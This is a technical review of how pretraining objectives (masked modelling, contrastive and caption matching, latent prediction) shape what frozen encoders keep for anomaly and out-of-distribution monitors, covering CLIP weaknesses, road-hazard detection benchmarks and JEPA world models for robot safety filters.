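In *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) claimed that reconstruction is the better basis for a monitor that looks for subtle anomalies, which the linear account would not lead one to expect. They used masked image modelling, which hides patches of an image and trains the network to predict them, in this case as codes from a separate autoencoder rather than as raw pixels. They argued that classification and view matching reward shortcuts that separate known categories but reveal little about what normal images look like. The follow-up paper gives the example of a classifier that recognises cats by their pointed ears and so mistakes a fox for a cat.

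The table gives their average AUROC for three sets of normal images, each tested against several other datasets.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.985 | 0.867 | 0.988 |
| MoCo v3 (joint embedding) | 0.936 | 0.758 | 0.860 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.989 |

The encoder in the last row went through two further rounds of training, one on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a very large photograph collection, and one on the normal dataset. Li and colleagues also report that masked pretraining alone gave AUROCs of 0.745, 0.622 and 0.511, the last of which is close to chance. Adding only the training on ImageNet-21k labels raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 0.931 and the ImageNet-30 figure to 0.982. Masked pretraining may be an excellent starting point for fine-tuning, but these results give little support for using its frozen features.

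In the follow-up, *MOODv2*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) also concede that ImageNet-21k probably contains images much like those in the usual test sets, which makes the anomalies less unfamiliar than they appear. They therefore chose test images unlikely to overlap with it. With ImageNet as the normal data, the masked image model BEiT reached an average AUROC of 0.957, while a label-trained encoder and MoCo v3 reached about 0.785 with their best scoring rules and DINOv2 reached only 0.636. *MOODv2* says that a well-prepared masked model needs no fine-tuning on the normal data, although its proposed method still includes that step.

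Later results make it seem much less likely that the objectives themselves cause the gap. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also used ImageNet as the normal data and scored DINOv2 embeddings by their distance from the nearest normal ones. The average AUROC was 0.922, with an FPR95 of 28.3%. Only two of the four test sets, iNaturalist and Textures, have counterparts in *MOODv2*, but DINOv2 did well on both (0.977 and 0.927). Its features evidently contain enough information to detect such anomalies, so the earlier figure of 0.636 is probably due in large part to the scoring rules or other details of the set-up.

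Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared a wider range of encoders. Using the same nearest-neighbour rule, twelve encoders had average FPR95s ranging from 30.1% for a large CLIP model to 50.0% for a label-trained one. BEiTv2, a successor to BEiT, had an average of 42.6%. The encoders differ in size and training data as well as objective, so these results don't rank the objectives either, but a general advantage of masked modelling should have been easier to see. An encoder's accuracy at naming objects did not reliably predict its OOD detection performance.

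By 2026, researchers' interest had shifted to methods that keep the encoder frozen. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies its detectors to a single embedding per input from a frozen encoder. The image encoders are three generations of DINO and one model trained with labels, and the text encoders are language models.

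### Finding the hairline crack

OOD benchmarks mostly test whether a whole photograph belongs to an unfamiliar category. Factory inspection is closer to the three-feature example, and pixel reconstruction has done badly at it. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) compared pretrained encoders for detecting product defects and got its worst results with MAE and far better ones with DINOv2. One would expect this ranking if pixel reconstruction captures faint features poorly, but DINOv2 was also trained on a larger and more varied dataset.

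The method itself uses reconstruction, but at a later stage, when it trains a decoder on images of flawless products to rebuild the features of a frozen encoder. The decoder has never rebuilt the features of a crack, so it should rebuild them poorly, and the monitor flags places where the rebuilt features differ from the encoder's. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the AUROC was 0.999 on MVTec AD, the most widely used collection of product photographs, and 0.921 on Real-IAD, which includes tiny defects. Each image's score is the average over only the 1% of pixels with the largest differences, or 0.1% for Real-IAD, so that normal pixels don't dilute small defects.

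The size of a defect matters even with a good encoder. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) found, in two encoders with different kinds of pretraining, that the distance between embeddings grows with the number of pixels an anomaly covers. A hairline crack covers few pixels, so it should change the embedding less than a larger defect would.

The scoring rule can compensate for some of the limits that the pretraining objective imposes. Janiak and colleagues studied the Mahalanobis distance, a density score that magnifies small shifts in the directions where normal images vary least. For one label-trained encoder, most of the useful signal lay in those directions.

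Fine-tuning with the wrong objective can also damage good features. In *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, Reiss and Hoshen (2021) fine-tuned an encoder pretrained on ImageNet labels, using normal images and the standard contrastive loss. Anomaly detection quickly got worse. Before fine-tuning, the normal images, such as a set of aeroplanes, occupied a small region of the embedding space, and anomalies stood out by lying outside it. The contrastive loss pushes different images apart, so it spread the aeroplanes over the whole space and left no empty region for anomalies. Reiss and Hoshen fixed this by measuring the angles in the loss from the centre of the normal embeddings instead of from the origin. The images could then move apart from each other without moving away from the centre. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10, treating one class at a time as normal, reached 0.986.

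### Comparing pretraining with no pretraining

None of these comparisons measures how much an objective contributes beyond the network's architecture. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, measured this for sensor readings and other data recorded over time. They trained the same network with seven objectives, including masked reconstruction, prediction of the next stretch of signal, and several that match altered views. The control was an untrained copy with random weights. They then froze each encoder, trained a linear readout on it, and tested how well it detected anomalies in five datasets, including data from spacecraft telemetry and a water-treatment plant.

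That makes 35 objective-dataset pairs. The number of pairs in which pretraining beat the random encoder depended on how the researchers counted a detection.

| Measure | Linear readout | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Point-adjusted F1 | 19 of 35 | 26 of 35 |
| Event-wise F1 | 33 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Affiliation F1 | 19 of 35 | 29 of 35 |

F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that were correct. The point-adjusted version counts an entire anomaly as found if the monitor flags any moment in it, which is lenient towards poorly timed alarms. The event-wise version counts whole events, and the affiliation version measures how close in time the alarms are to the true anomalies.

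With a linear readout, pretrained encoders beat random ones only slightly more than half the time on two of the three measures. They won more often with the small neural network, which suggests that they often hold useful information in a form a linear readout cannot extract. Even an encoder that beats random weights can be useless as a monitor. On the water-treatment data, every pretrained encoder did worse than the random one on the point-adjusted and affiliation measures, and one that beat it on the event-wise measure had an F1 of just 2.86%.

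An encoder with random weights can compete with pretrained ones because it has not been trained to discard any information, so a readout can be trained to use whatever its outputs happen to preserve. In pretraining, the objective shapes what information the encoder preserves, and that information may or may not be what the monitor needs.

No objective was best throughout. LeJEPA, which matches altered views, led on one of the spacecraft datasets by two measures, and next-stretch prediction led on another by one measure. LeJEPA never beat random weights at forecasting. Major and colleagues suspect that its training separates distinct states well but discards the moment-to-moment continuity that a forecast needs. Their augmentations for LeJEPA disturb the fast components of a signal and leave the slow trend. According to the content–style theory, training could therefore also discard a fault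 that appears only as rapid jitter, but they did not test for this.

The networks had only eight layers and were pretrained on about 680,000 series. The result may not hold for larger image and text encoders, which have been pretrained on far more data. The control needs few enough resources that any builder could include it.

### Making the encoder record the augmentation

Developers of joint-embedding methods recognised this problem early. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that an encoder trained to ignore colour does poorly at telling red cars from yellow ones. They trained one shared network with several embeddings, each invariant to all but one augmentation. Joining the embeddings gave the best results on every classification task they tried.

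The three-feature example shows why this can work. For an embedding that is allowed to respond to colour, the colour cast has no augmentation noise and scores 1.00. With room for two features, this embedding keeps the colour cast and the crack and drops the shape. The ordinary embedding keeps the crack and the shape. Together they cover all three features, but they use four numbers instead of two.

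More recent methods aim for equivariance, which means that the embedding changes in a predictable way when the input does. If T(x, a) is the image x after an augmentation with setting a, such as a rotation by 30 degrees, the two aims are

invariance: f(T(x, a)) = f(x)

equivariance: f(T(x, a)) = φ(f(x), a)

where φ is a predictor that receives the original embedding and the setting. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) trains such a predictor alongside an ordinary invariance objective. Other methods have the network infer the setting from the altered image, which it can do only if the embedding records the alteration.

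An encoder that completely ignores the augmentation also satisfies the equivariance equation if the predictor returns the representation unchanged and disregards a. This may partly explain why *EquiCaps* (2025) found that existing methods with a predictor improved very little on purely invariant ones when several changes to a three-dimensional object occurred together. The paper proposes an architecture that needs no predictor. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) points out that many methods impose equivariance on a single summary vector for the whole image, after most of the spatial detail has been lost, which can limit sensitivity to small geometric changes.

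The benefit to a monitor also depends on whether the cue resembles an augmentation the developers included. Training an encoder to record rotation does not make it record fog or facial expressions, and the rotation-predicting encoder in Yang and colleagues' experiments was no better than guessing at unfamiliar faces. These methods are more promising when the cue is a change of colour, sharpness or viewing angle, but their developers have mostly tested them on object recognition and pose estimation. An embedding that records more alterations also adds irrelevant variation to a distance score, so a builder without labels could end up with a worse detector.

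## Objectives that match images to captions, and what road monitors detect with them

Developers using a joint-embedding method influence what the encoder discards by choosing the augmentations, while in caption matching much of that influence comes from the people who wrote the captions. The caption of a street photograph may mention the car and the city but not a light haze, in which case recording the haze does little to help the encoder match the image to its caption.

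### The loss on a batch of captioned images

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder both output vectors scaled to length 1. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. If uᵢ is the embedding of image i and vⱼ the embedding of caption j, the loss for image i, in the form that *VeCLIP* (2023) gives, is

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

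This is SimCLR's loss with a caption in place of the second altered image. The other half of the loss compares each caption with all N images in the same way, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The temperature τ is 0.01 at the end of CLIP's pretraining, according to *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024).

Suppose a batch contains two photographs, one of a hazy street with the caption "a car on a city street" and another with the caption "a dog on a beach". If the street photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.15 to the other, the difference divided by τ (0.01) is 15. The loss for that photograph is then about 0.0000003, so recording the haze could hardly lower it further.

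Now suppose the batch contains two photographs of the same street, one clear and one hazy, and both have the caption "a car on a city street". Identical captions have identical embeddings, so the loss for each image is log 2 = 0.69 whatever the image encoder outputs. The caption half of the loss is lowest, also at 0.69, when the two images are equally similar to the caption. Separating the two images lowers the loss only if the captions differ. If the hazy photograph's caption were "a car on a foggy street", an image that was just 0.02 more similar to its own caption than to the other would have a loss of 0.13 instead of 0.69.

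An ideal encoder could therefore give two images the same embedding if people would be equally likely to write any given caption for either one, but the loss does not require this. Haze can shift an image's embedding at right angles to all the caption embeddings, which leaves the relative sizes of its similarities to the captions unchanged. Because the embedding has a fixed length, the shift only shrinks all the similarities by the same proportion, about 5% if haze takes up 10% of the squared length. SimCLR, by contrast, directly penalises an embedding that records anything its augmentations alter. This difference may partly explain why caption-trained encoders keep camera and compression traces that no caption mentions.

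Incomplete captions can be useful for object recognition. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) describes how they can act as a regulariser that steers a model towards stable content shared by image and text. A fog monitor, however, needs the image content that varies with the weather.

### What people leave out of captions

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated how often captions contain four kinds of information. One of their sources was LAION-2B, the collection of web images and text used to train the OpenCLIP models. They searched it for keywords such as "right of", then read 100 matches for each kind of information to see how many described something visible in the image.

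| Information in the caption | Captions with a keyword | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Count | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Absence of something | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Before or after an event | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions. Kamath and colleagues explain the gaps with a theory from linguistics that people say only as much as the situation requires. Someone who writes "a cat left of a dog" implies that the position matters, so most people write "a cat and a dog". Similarly, few readers need to know that a group has exactly six cats.

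If the cause is how people write captions, collecting more of the same kind should not help much. In tests of the four skills, open-source models scored 54 percentage points below people on average, and neither using larger models nor adding more data or captions translated from other languages closed the gap. But changing the instructions given to caption writers did help. For the same photographs, the instructions used for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many counts and spatial relations as the original instructions, and Kamath and colleagues improved models by fine-tuning them on captions written with better instructions.

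They did not count weather words. Captions probably mention thick fog more than light haze, because thick fog is often the most striking thing in a photograph, but this is only a guess. If it is right, training would push the encoder more strongly to record thick fog.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration of what CLIP misses. Tong and colleagues searched two large photograph collections for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in a CLIP encoder but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

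The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing gives 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. In late 2023, every vision-language model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 points lower than people.

To test CLIP more directly, Tong and colleagues turned some of the questions into short descriptions and sorted them into nine patterns with 15 pairs each. An encoder must match both images in a pair to the right descriptions. The table gives the percentage of pairs matched by the smaller version of OpenAI's original encoder and by the best of the ten encoders tested, along with the average for all ten.

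| Pattern | OpenAI CLIP | DFN ViT-H | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Written text | 6.7 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Position and relation | 13.3 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| Presence of a feature | 13.3 | 26.7 | 19.3 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 26.7 | 22.7 |
| Structure | 20.0 | 46.7 | 30.0 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 | 34.7 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
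| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 57.3 |
| All patterns | 19.3 | 39.3 | 29.3 |

The encoders did best on colour and worst on orientation, roughly as the caption counts would suggest. Larger encoders or larger images alone did not solve the problem. An encoder with 5 billion parameters averaged 33.3%, less than DFN ViT-H, which has about 1 billion. Feeding larger images to three of the encoders raised one average from 19.3% to 20.0% and lowered the other two, from 37.8% to 37.0% and from 39.3% to 34.8%.

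Differences between individual patterns are less reliable. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) notes that each pair accounts for 6.67 points of its category's score and warns against interpreting such scores individually. Averaging over ten encoders helps only partly, because all of them were tested on the same 15 pairs. Tong and colleagues chose the original pairs because one of OpenAI's encoders confused them, so the low scores of OpenAI's models partly reflect that selection. The other encoders weren't used to choose the pairs, so their scores are better evidence of a common weakness.

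Two images with a CLIP similarity of 0.95 can still have distinguishable embeddings. Vectors of length 1 with that cosine are √(2 − 2 · 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, so a linear probe with weights of length 1 could give them scores that differ by up to that much, about 16 times the difference that sufficed to match the foggy street to its caption. The matching test also depends on the text encoder, which a monitor that reads image embeddings does not use. The benchmark therefore gives reason to doubt monitors that compare CLIP embeddings by similarity, but a trained probe may still detect the dog's orientation.

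### Adding DINOv2 features

Tong and colleagues next gave the vision-language model LLaVA features from both CLIP and DINOv2. They added the two sets of features together in different proportions, then trained the rest of the model in the usual way. The table gives the share of MMVP pairs that LLaVA answered correctly and its score on a separate instruction-following test.

| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | Instruction following |
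|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

The mixture with 75% DINOv2 answered more pairs correctly than either encoder alone, so CLIP's features contributed something that DINOv2's did not. But adding the vectors made it harder for the language model to follow instructions. Tong and colleagues avoided this by keeping the two sets of patch vectors separate and alternating them in the input. The MMVP score rose to 16.7% and the instruction score to 82.8. For the stronger LLaVA-1.5, the same change raised the MMVP score from 24.7% to 28.0% but lowered the instruction score from 84.7 to 82.7.

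Even with both encoders, LLaVA scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and LLaVA-1.5 rose only from just below that level to slightly above it. LLaVA could score as low as 5.5% because a model that cannot tell the two images apart tends to give the same answer for both, and so fails the pair. Enlarging the images gave LLaVA more patch vectors than combining the encoders did but raised its score only to 6.0%, so the longer input does not explain the gain. Tong and colleagues report similar improvements with the masked autoencoder MAE and with MoCo v3 in place of DINOv2. Neither was trained to match images to captions, and their objectives are quite different from each other.

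### The same failures in 2026

Later models score considerably higher. *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (2026) reports an average of 61.5% on the nine patterns for an embedding model built on a multimodal language model. In its comparison, every embedding model of this type beat the CLIP-based ones.

Other methods, including DIVA, GenHancer and un²CLIP, retrain CLIP itself, using feedback from a generative model to make the image encoder keep more detail. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) combined this feedback with a contrastive objective and improved the benchmark scores of all six CLIP encoders it tested. The success of these methods suggests that the original objective, and not just the network's size, limited what CLIP's embeddings represented well.

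However, a model that scores better on this benchmark may not detect road hazards any better. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that recent variants with better perception of detail still favour the centre of the image. A monitor built on such a variant could detect large, central objects well but respond weakly to a mattress near the edge of the frame.

Using a different layer takes less work than retraining. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) decomposed the activations of several CLIP layers into separate concepts. Earlier layers mainly represented colours and simple patterns, middle layers represented objects, and later layers represented whole scenes. Fog reduces contrast and washes out colours, so an earlier layer may suit a fog monitor better than the final embedding, though the study did not test a fog monitor.

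### Nineteen encoders on the road

If captions alone determined what an encoder keeps, CLIP should detect light fog poorly. Keser and colleagues tested this kind of monitor with 19 encoders: eight versions of CLIP, five of DINO, four of DINOv2 and two of Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a text prompt. Its developers trained it on images with boxes around objects and phrases describing those objects, so its objective rewards information about where things are.

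The normal images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. The researchers fitted five scoring rules to the embeddings of its training images:

- the average similarity to all the training images
- the similarity to their mean
- a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal embeddings
- a Gaussian mixture
- a normalizing flow

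The abnormal images included Cityscapes scenes with artificial fog, rain, lens flare or pasted-in objects, and real photographs of lost cargo and other small hazards on German roads. The tests on real fog, night, rain and snow used a separate collection, ACDC, with its own clear-weather photographs as the normal images.

The table gives the FPR95 with a normalizing flow, where lower is better. It shows one strong version each of CLIP, DINO and Grounding DINO, and one of the two DINOv2 versions in the main comparison.

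| Encoder | Light fog | Heavy fog | Real fog | Real rain | Lost cargo | Pasted-in objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grounding DINO SwinB | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

CLIP missed about half of the light fog, but DINOv2 missed nearly all of it. DINOv2 had helped LLaVA with visual details, so success with one kind of detail doesn't reliably predict success with another. DINOv2 is trained to give similar outputs for versions of an image that differ in colour and sharpness, which could explain its weakness in fog. But DINO is trained to do much the same, and it did far better.

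The scoring rule matters as much as the encoder. When a Gaussian mixture replaced the flow, Grounding DINO's FPR95 for light fog rose from 0.36 to 0.79, well above CLIP's 0.57. DINOv2 was poor with both, at 0.92 and 0.88. For lost cargo, however, the largest CLIP ResNet did better with the mixture (0.23) than with the flow (0.37).

Images labeled "rain" also contain quite different cues. Grounding DINO with a flow detected all the artificial rain, which consists of drops on the lens, but missed about a third of ACDC's rain photographs, which mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. On street scenes from India, most encoders had an FPR95 of 0. Differences in camera and image processing may have contributed to that result, along with the unfamiliar vehicles and roads.

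A monitor without a foundation model can do very well on some of these tests. GradNorm, which uses gradients inside the car's own segmentation network, had an FPR95 of 0.06 for heavy fog and 0.00 for artificial rain. But it missed 94% of the pasted-in objects, and it needs access to that network. Autoencoders trained only on Cityscapes missed at least 81% of the images with artificial rain, whichever scoring rule was used. Speed may also affect the choice of monitor. On the researchers' hardware, the CLIP encoder with a ResNet-50 processed about 64 full-size frames per second and Grounding DINO SwinB about 16, so Grounding DINO could check only every second frame from a camera that records 30 frames per second.

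### Which differences come from the objective?

The four encoders in the table differ in objective, training data, architecture and size. Keser and colleagues credit Grounding DINO's success partly to its Swin Transformer architecture, which combines information from small and large regions of an image. They also combined features from its last three layers, a step they describe for no other encoder. Unlike the others, DINOv2 had both Cityscapes and ACDC in its pretraining data.

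Several of the encoders use the same 50-layer network, ResNet-50, so comparing them removes the difference in architecture. The table gives the FPR95 with a Gaussian mixture, then with a flow.

| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | Heavy fog | Artificial rain | Lost cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| CLIP | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.52 |
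| DINO | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.88 |

In this table, pretraining on ImageNet labels works better than CLIP for detecting weather changes, but worse for detecting lost cargo. Keser and colleagues conclude that ImageNet training captures enough to detect changes in the environment, while the more varied objectives and data of foundation models help with unfamiliar objects. That fits the idea that captions help by naming many kinds of objects that ImageNet's categories lack. But CLIP's 400 million captioned images also show many more kinds of objects, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the captions from that of the images.

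The figure of 0.53 for CLIP in heavy fog is doubtful. The full results in the appendix list 0.23 for the same encoder and flow, and 0.53 for the support vector machine, so the figure in the main comparison was probably copied from the wrong column. Keser and colleagues print 0.53 in the conference version too. If 0.23 is right, the two kinds of pretraining perform almost equally well when the monitor uses a flow, and ImageNet is ahead in heavy fog only with the Gaussian mixture.

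Comparing DINO with the label-trained network comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, because both have the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet images, DINO without the labels. The label-trained network did far better on all three tests with both scoring rules. When both used the vision transformer ViT-B/16 instead, DINO did better on artificial rain, with an FPR95 of 0.03 using a flow, compared with 0.12 for the label-trained network. Changing only the architecture lowered DINO's FPR95 on that test from 0.85 to 0.03, a larger difference than the objective made with either architecture.

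Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers downloaded finished networks, whose developers probably used different augmentations and training schedules. The flow may also have fitted the DINO ResNet-50's embeddings badly. It missed 89% of ACDC's real foggy images, while simple similarity to the mean embedding missed 42%, so the embeddings contained more information about fog than the flow's score captured.

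A cleaner experiment would train one architecture from scratch on one set of captioned images, using several objectives such as caption matching, view matching and reconstruction. Every run would use the same amount of computation, and each objective would be repeated from several random starts. Researchers would then test density scores and linear probes on the same layers of each network, using matched pairs of clear and foggy scenes. To test the role of captions, they could train two CLIP models on identical images, one with captions that mention the weather and one with the weather words removed. If only the first model's embeddings revealed haze, the difference would have to come from the captions.

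### Does filtering flagged images help?

Keser and colleagues also tested whether their best monitor, Grounding DINO SwinB with a flow, identifies images on which another network makes mistakes. They took three segmentation networks, trained on Cityscapes to assign every pixel a category such as "road" or "car", and ran them on the Indian street scenes. The monitor ranked the scenes by how closely they resembled Cityscapes, and the researchers kept only the highest-ranked ones.

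The table gives the mean intersection over union in percent. This is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a category divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over categories.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Top 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Top 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Top 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

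All three networks improved at every step, although the monitor had no access to them. The ranking therefore contains some information about where they fail. However, the gain of 4 to 6 points required setting aside three quarters of the images. The researchers did not test whether a simpler ranking, such as one based on the segmentation network's own confidence, would produce a similar gain.

The usual alarm threshold would not have produced this gain. On the Indian scenes, the same monitor had an FPR95 of 0, so a threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images would have rejected practically all the Indian ones, including those the networks handled best. A car using that threshold on these roads would hand over control for the whole drive. The experiment also assumes that whatever takes over never fails.

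## Objectives that predict the next state, and the robot safety filters built on them

A robot's world model learns from recordings of the robot's own movements, without captions. Developers train the model to predict how the embedding of a scene changes after an action, and a safety filter uses those predictions to decide whether an action is safe. The objective favours properties of the scene that are easy to predict, so the embedding can omit hazards that are plainly visible but hard to predict. It can also omit predictable hazards if the training doesn't require the encoder to record them.

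### Predicting an embedding instead of an image

Suppose a warehouse robot must stop whenever a lamp on the wall is red. Each training example consists of two consecutive camera frames, xₜ and xₜ₊₁, and the action aₜ that the robot took between them. The encoder f computes the embeddings zₜ = f(xₜ) and zₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁). A second network, the predictor P, receives zₜ and aₜ and estimates zₜ₊₁. The loss is the average squared distance between the estimate and the actual embedding:

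loss = average of ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

Researchers call this latent prediction, and models that use it joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). Training adjusts the encoder along with the predictor, so the encoder can lower the loss by producing embeddings that are easier to predict. As in other joint-embedding training, developers add a term to the loss to prevent collapse, in which every frame gets the same embedding. One such term, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution in every direction. Some world models instead use a frozen image encoder, so only the predictor learns from this loss, and the encoder's limits come from its earlier pretraining.

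Suppose one number in the embedding records a property with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between its current and next values is ρ. The best linear prediction is ρ times the current value, and its average squared error is 1 − ρ². The robot's own position changes little between frames, so ρ might be 0.99 and the error 0.02. If the lamp is red or green at random in every frame, ρ is 0 and the error is 1. An encoder with limited capacity therefore lowers its loss by recording the position and leaving out the lamp. If nothing fixes the variance, the encoder can also shrink the lamp's number to zero, which removes the error.

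An unpredictable property can still be worth recording if it helps to predict something else. The lamp affects how the robot moves, because the robot stops at red. But the predictor already receives the action "stop", so the lamp's colour doesn't improve its prediction of the movement. A reconstruction objective, by contrast, would penalise an output image with the wrong colour.

### One relevant patch and six objectives

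Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a very similar situation. Each image is 12 by 12 pixels and shows a predictably moving background pattern, with a small corner patch that is either on or off. The patch changes at random and the agent cannot influence it, but it determines which action earns a reward. Pendharkar trained identical encoders with six objectives, then checked whether a linear probe could read the patch from the embedding. A second environment used a different background and added a marker for the agent.

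The table gives the probe's accuracy; guessing would give 0.50. Inverse dynamics means recovering the agent's action from the embeddings before and after it.

| Objective | Corner patch | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction, given the action | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Latent prediction favouring controllable features | 0.52 | 0.52 |
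| Inverse dynamics, random actions | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Latent prediction with rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The encoders that lost the corner patch still produced embeddings that varied in about 40 directions, so they had not collapsed. A patch's predictability affected accuracy much more than the size of the embedding did. When Pendharkar enlarged the embedding from 16 to 1,024 numbers, the accuracy of latent prediction rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. In a third environment, latent prediction kept a patch perfectly when the patch stayed constant, but the accuracy was 0.61 when the patch changed at random.

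Pendharkar also tested a patch that the agent's action switches on and off. A predictor that receives the action could in principle predict this patch exactly, but the probe's accuracy was still 0.51, so unpredictability does not explain everything. The loss did not penalise the encoder for recording the patch, but the background probably provided enough predictable variation without it.

Reconstruction kept every patch, including those that had no effect on the reward. Latent prediction with rewards added kept only the patches that affected the reward. It also needed few reward labels. The training data contained 20,000 transitions from one image to the next, and accuracy was 0.72 with 1% of them labeled, 0.77 with 2%, and 1.00 with 5%.

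### When the encoder drops what makes a robot fall

A broom balanced on a hand has an unstable mode, a direction in which a small deviation keeps growing unless someone corrects it. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that latent prediction can reach its lowest possible loss while the encoder drops every unstable mode. A system with two numbers is enough to show how:

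u′ = 1.2u + a

s′ = 0.5s + a

Here u is the tilt of the broom, s is a deviation that dies out on its own, a is the action, and the primes mark values one step later. Suppose the encoder outputs only s as its embedding z. The predictor can then compute the next embedding exactly as 0.5z + a, so the prediction loss is zero. If s follows a standard normal distribution, SIGReg is also satisfied. But if s starts at 0 and the robot does nothing, a tilt of 0.01 grows to about 0.95 in 25 steps while the embedding stays at 0.

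The proof shows that such an encoder is one of the best solutions, but not that training will find it, so Toso and colleagues trained world models on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They then derived a simple linear controller from each model's behaviour near the upright position. The controller failed in all ten trials when the model was trained with latent prediction and SIGReg, but succeeded in all ten when inverse dynamics replaced SIGReg.

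However, planners that used the SIGReg models to search over many action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials, so the models' embeddings must have contained a good deal of information about the pole. The objective apparently made that information harder for a linear controller to use, as happens with linear probes.

Their version of inverse dynamics recovers a whole sequence of actions from the first and last embeddings. In the broom example, an encoder that outputs only s can recover a single action as a = z′ − 0.5z, so recovering one action does not require recording the tilt. After two actions a₁ and a₂, the embedding is 0.25z + 0.5a₁ + a₂. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same final embedding but change the tilt by 2.4 and 1, so the encoder must also record the tilt to tell them apart. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that if the recovery is perfect,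 the encoder has kept every direction that the actions can reach within the sequence.

Toso and colleagues also tried the method on frozen image encoders, training only a small network on top. With the iBOT encoder, the linear controller succeeded in every trial when the world model was trained to predict several steps ahead, but in none when it was trained to predict only one. With DINOv2, it failed in every trial either way. They conclude that inverse dynamics cannot restore what a frozen encoder has discarded. This is true in general, but it may not explain the DINOv2 failure, because the small network also received the cart and pole's positions and velocities directly.

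### Hazards that the robot does not control

Inverse dynamics protects information about what the robot's actions change, but not about a person who steps into its path. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) combined latent prediction with inverse dynamics and used no other safeguard against collapse. In one test, the images contained one dot that the actions moved and another that moved at random. The embeddings varied in only two directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. Encoding the random dot would have increased the prediction error without helping to recover the actions.

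In another test, the actions moved a triangle but did not control its rotation. A decoder trained to redraw the images from the embeddings produced a blur averaged over all orientations. Even the state of an object that the robot moves indirectly may be harder to recover from the embeddings. In a task where the robot pushed a block, a linear probe explained 66% of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 93% for a model trained with SIGReg.

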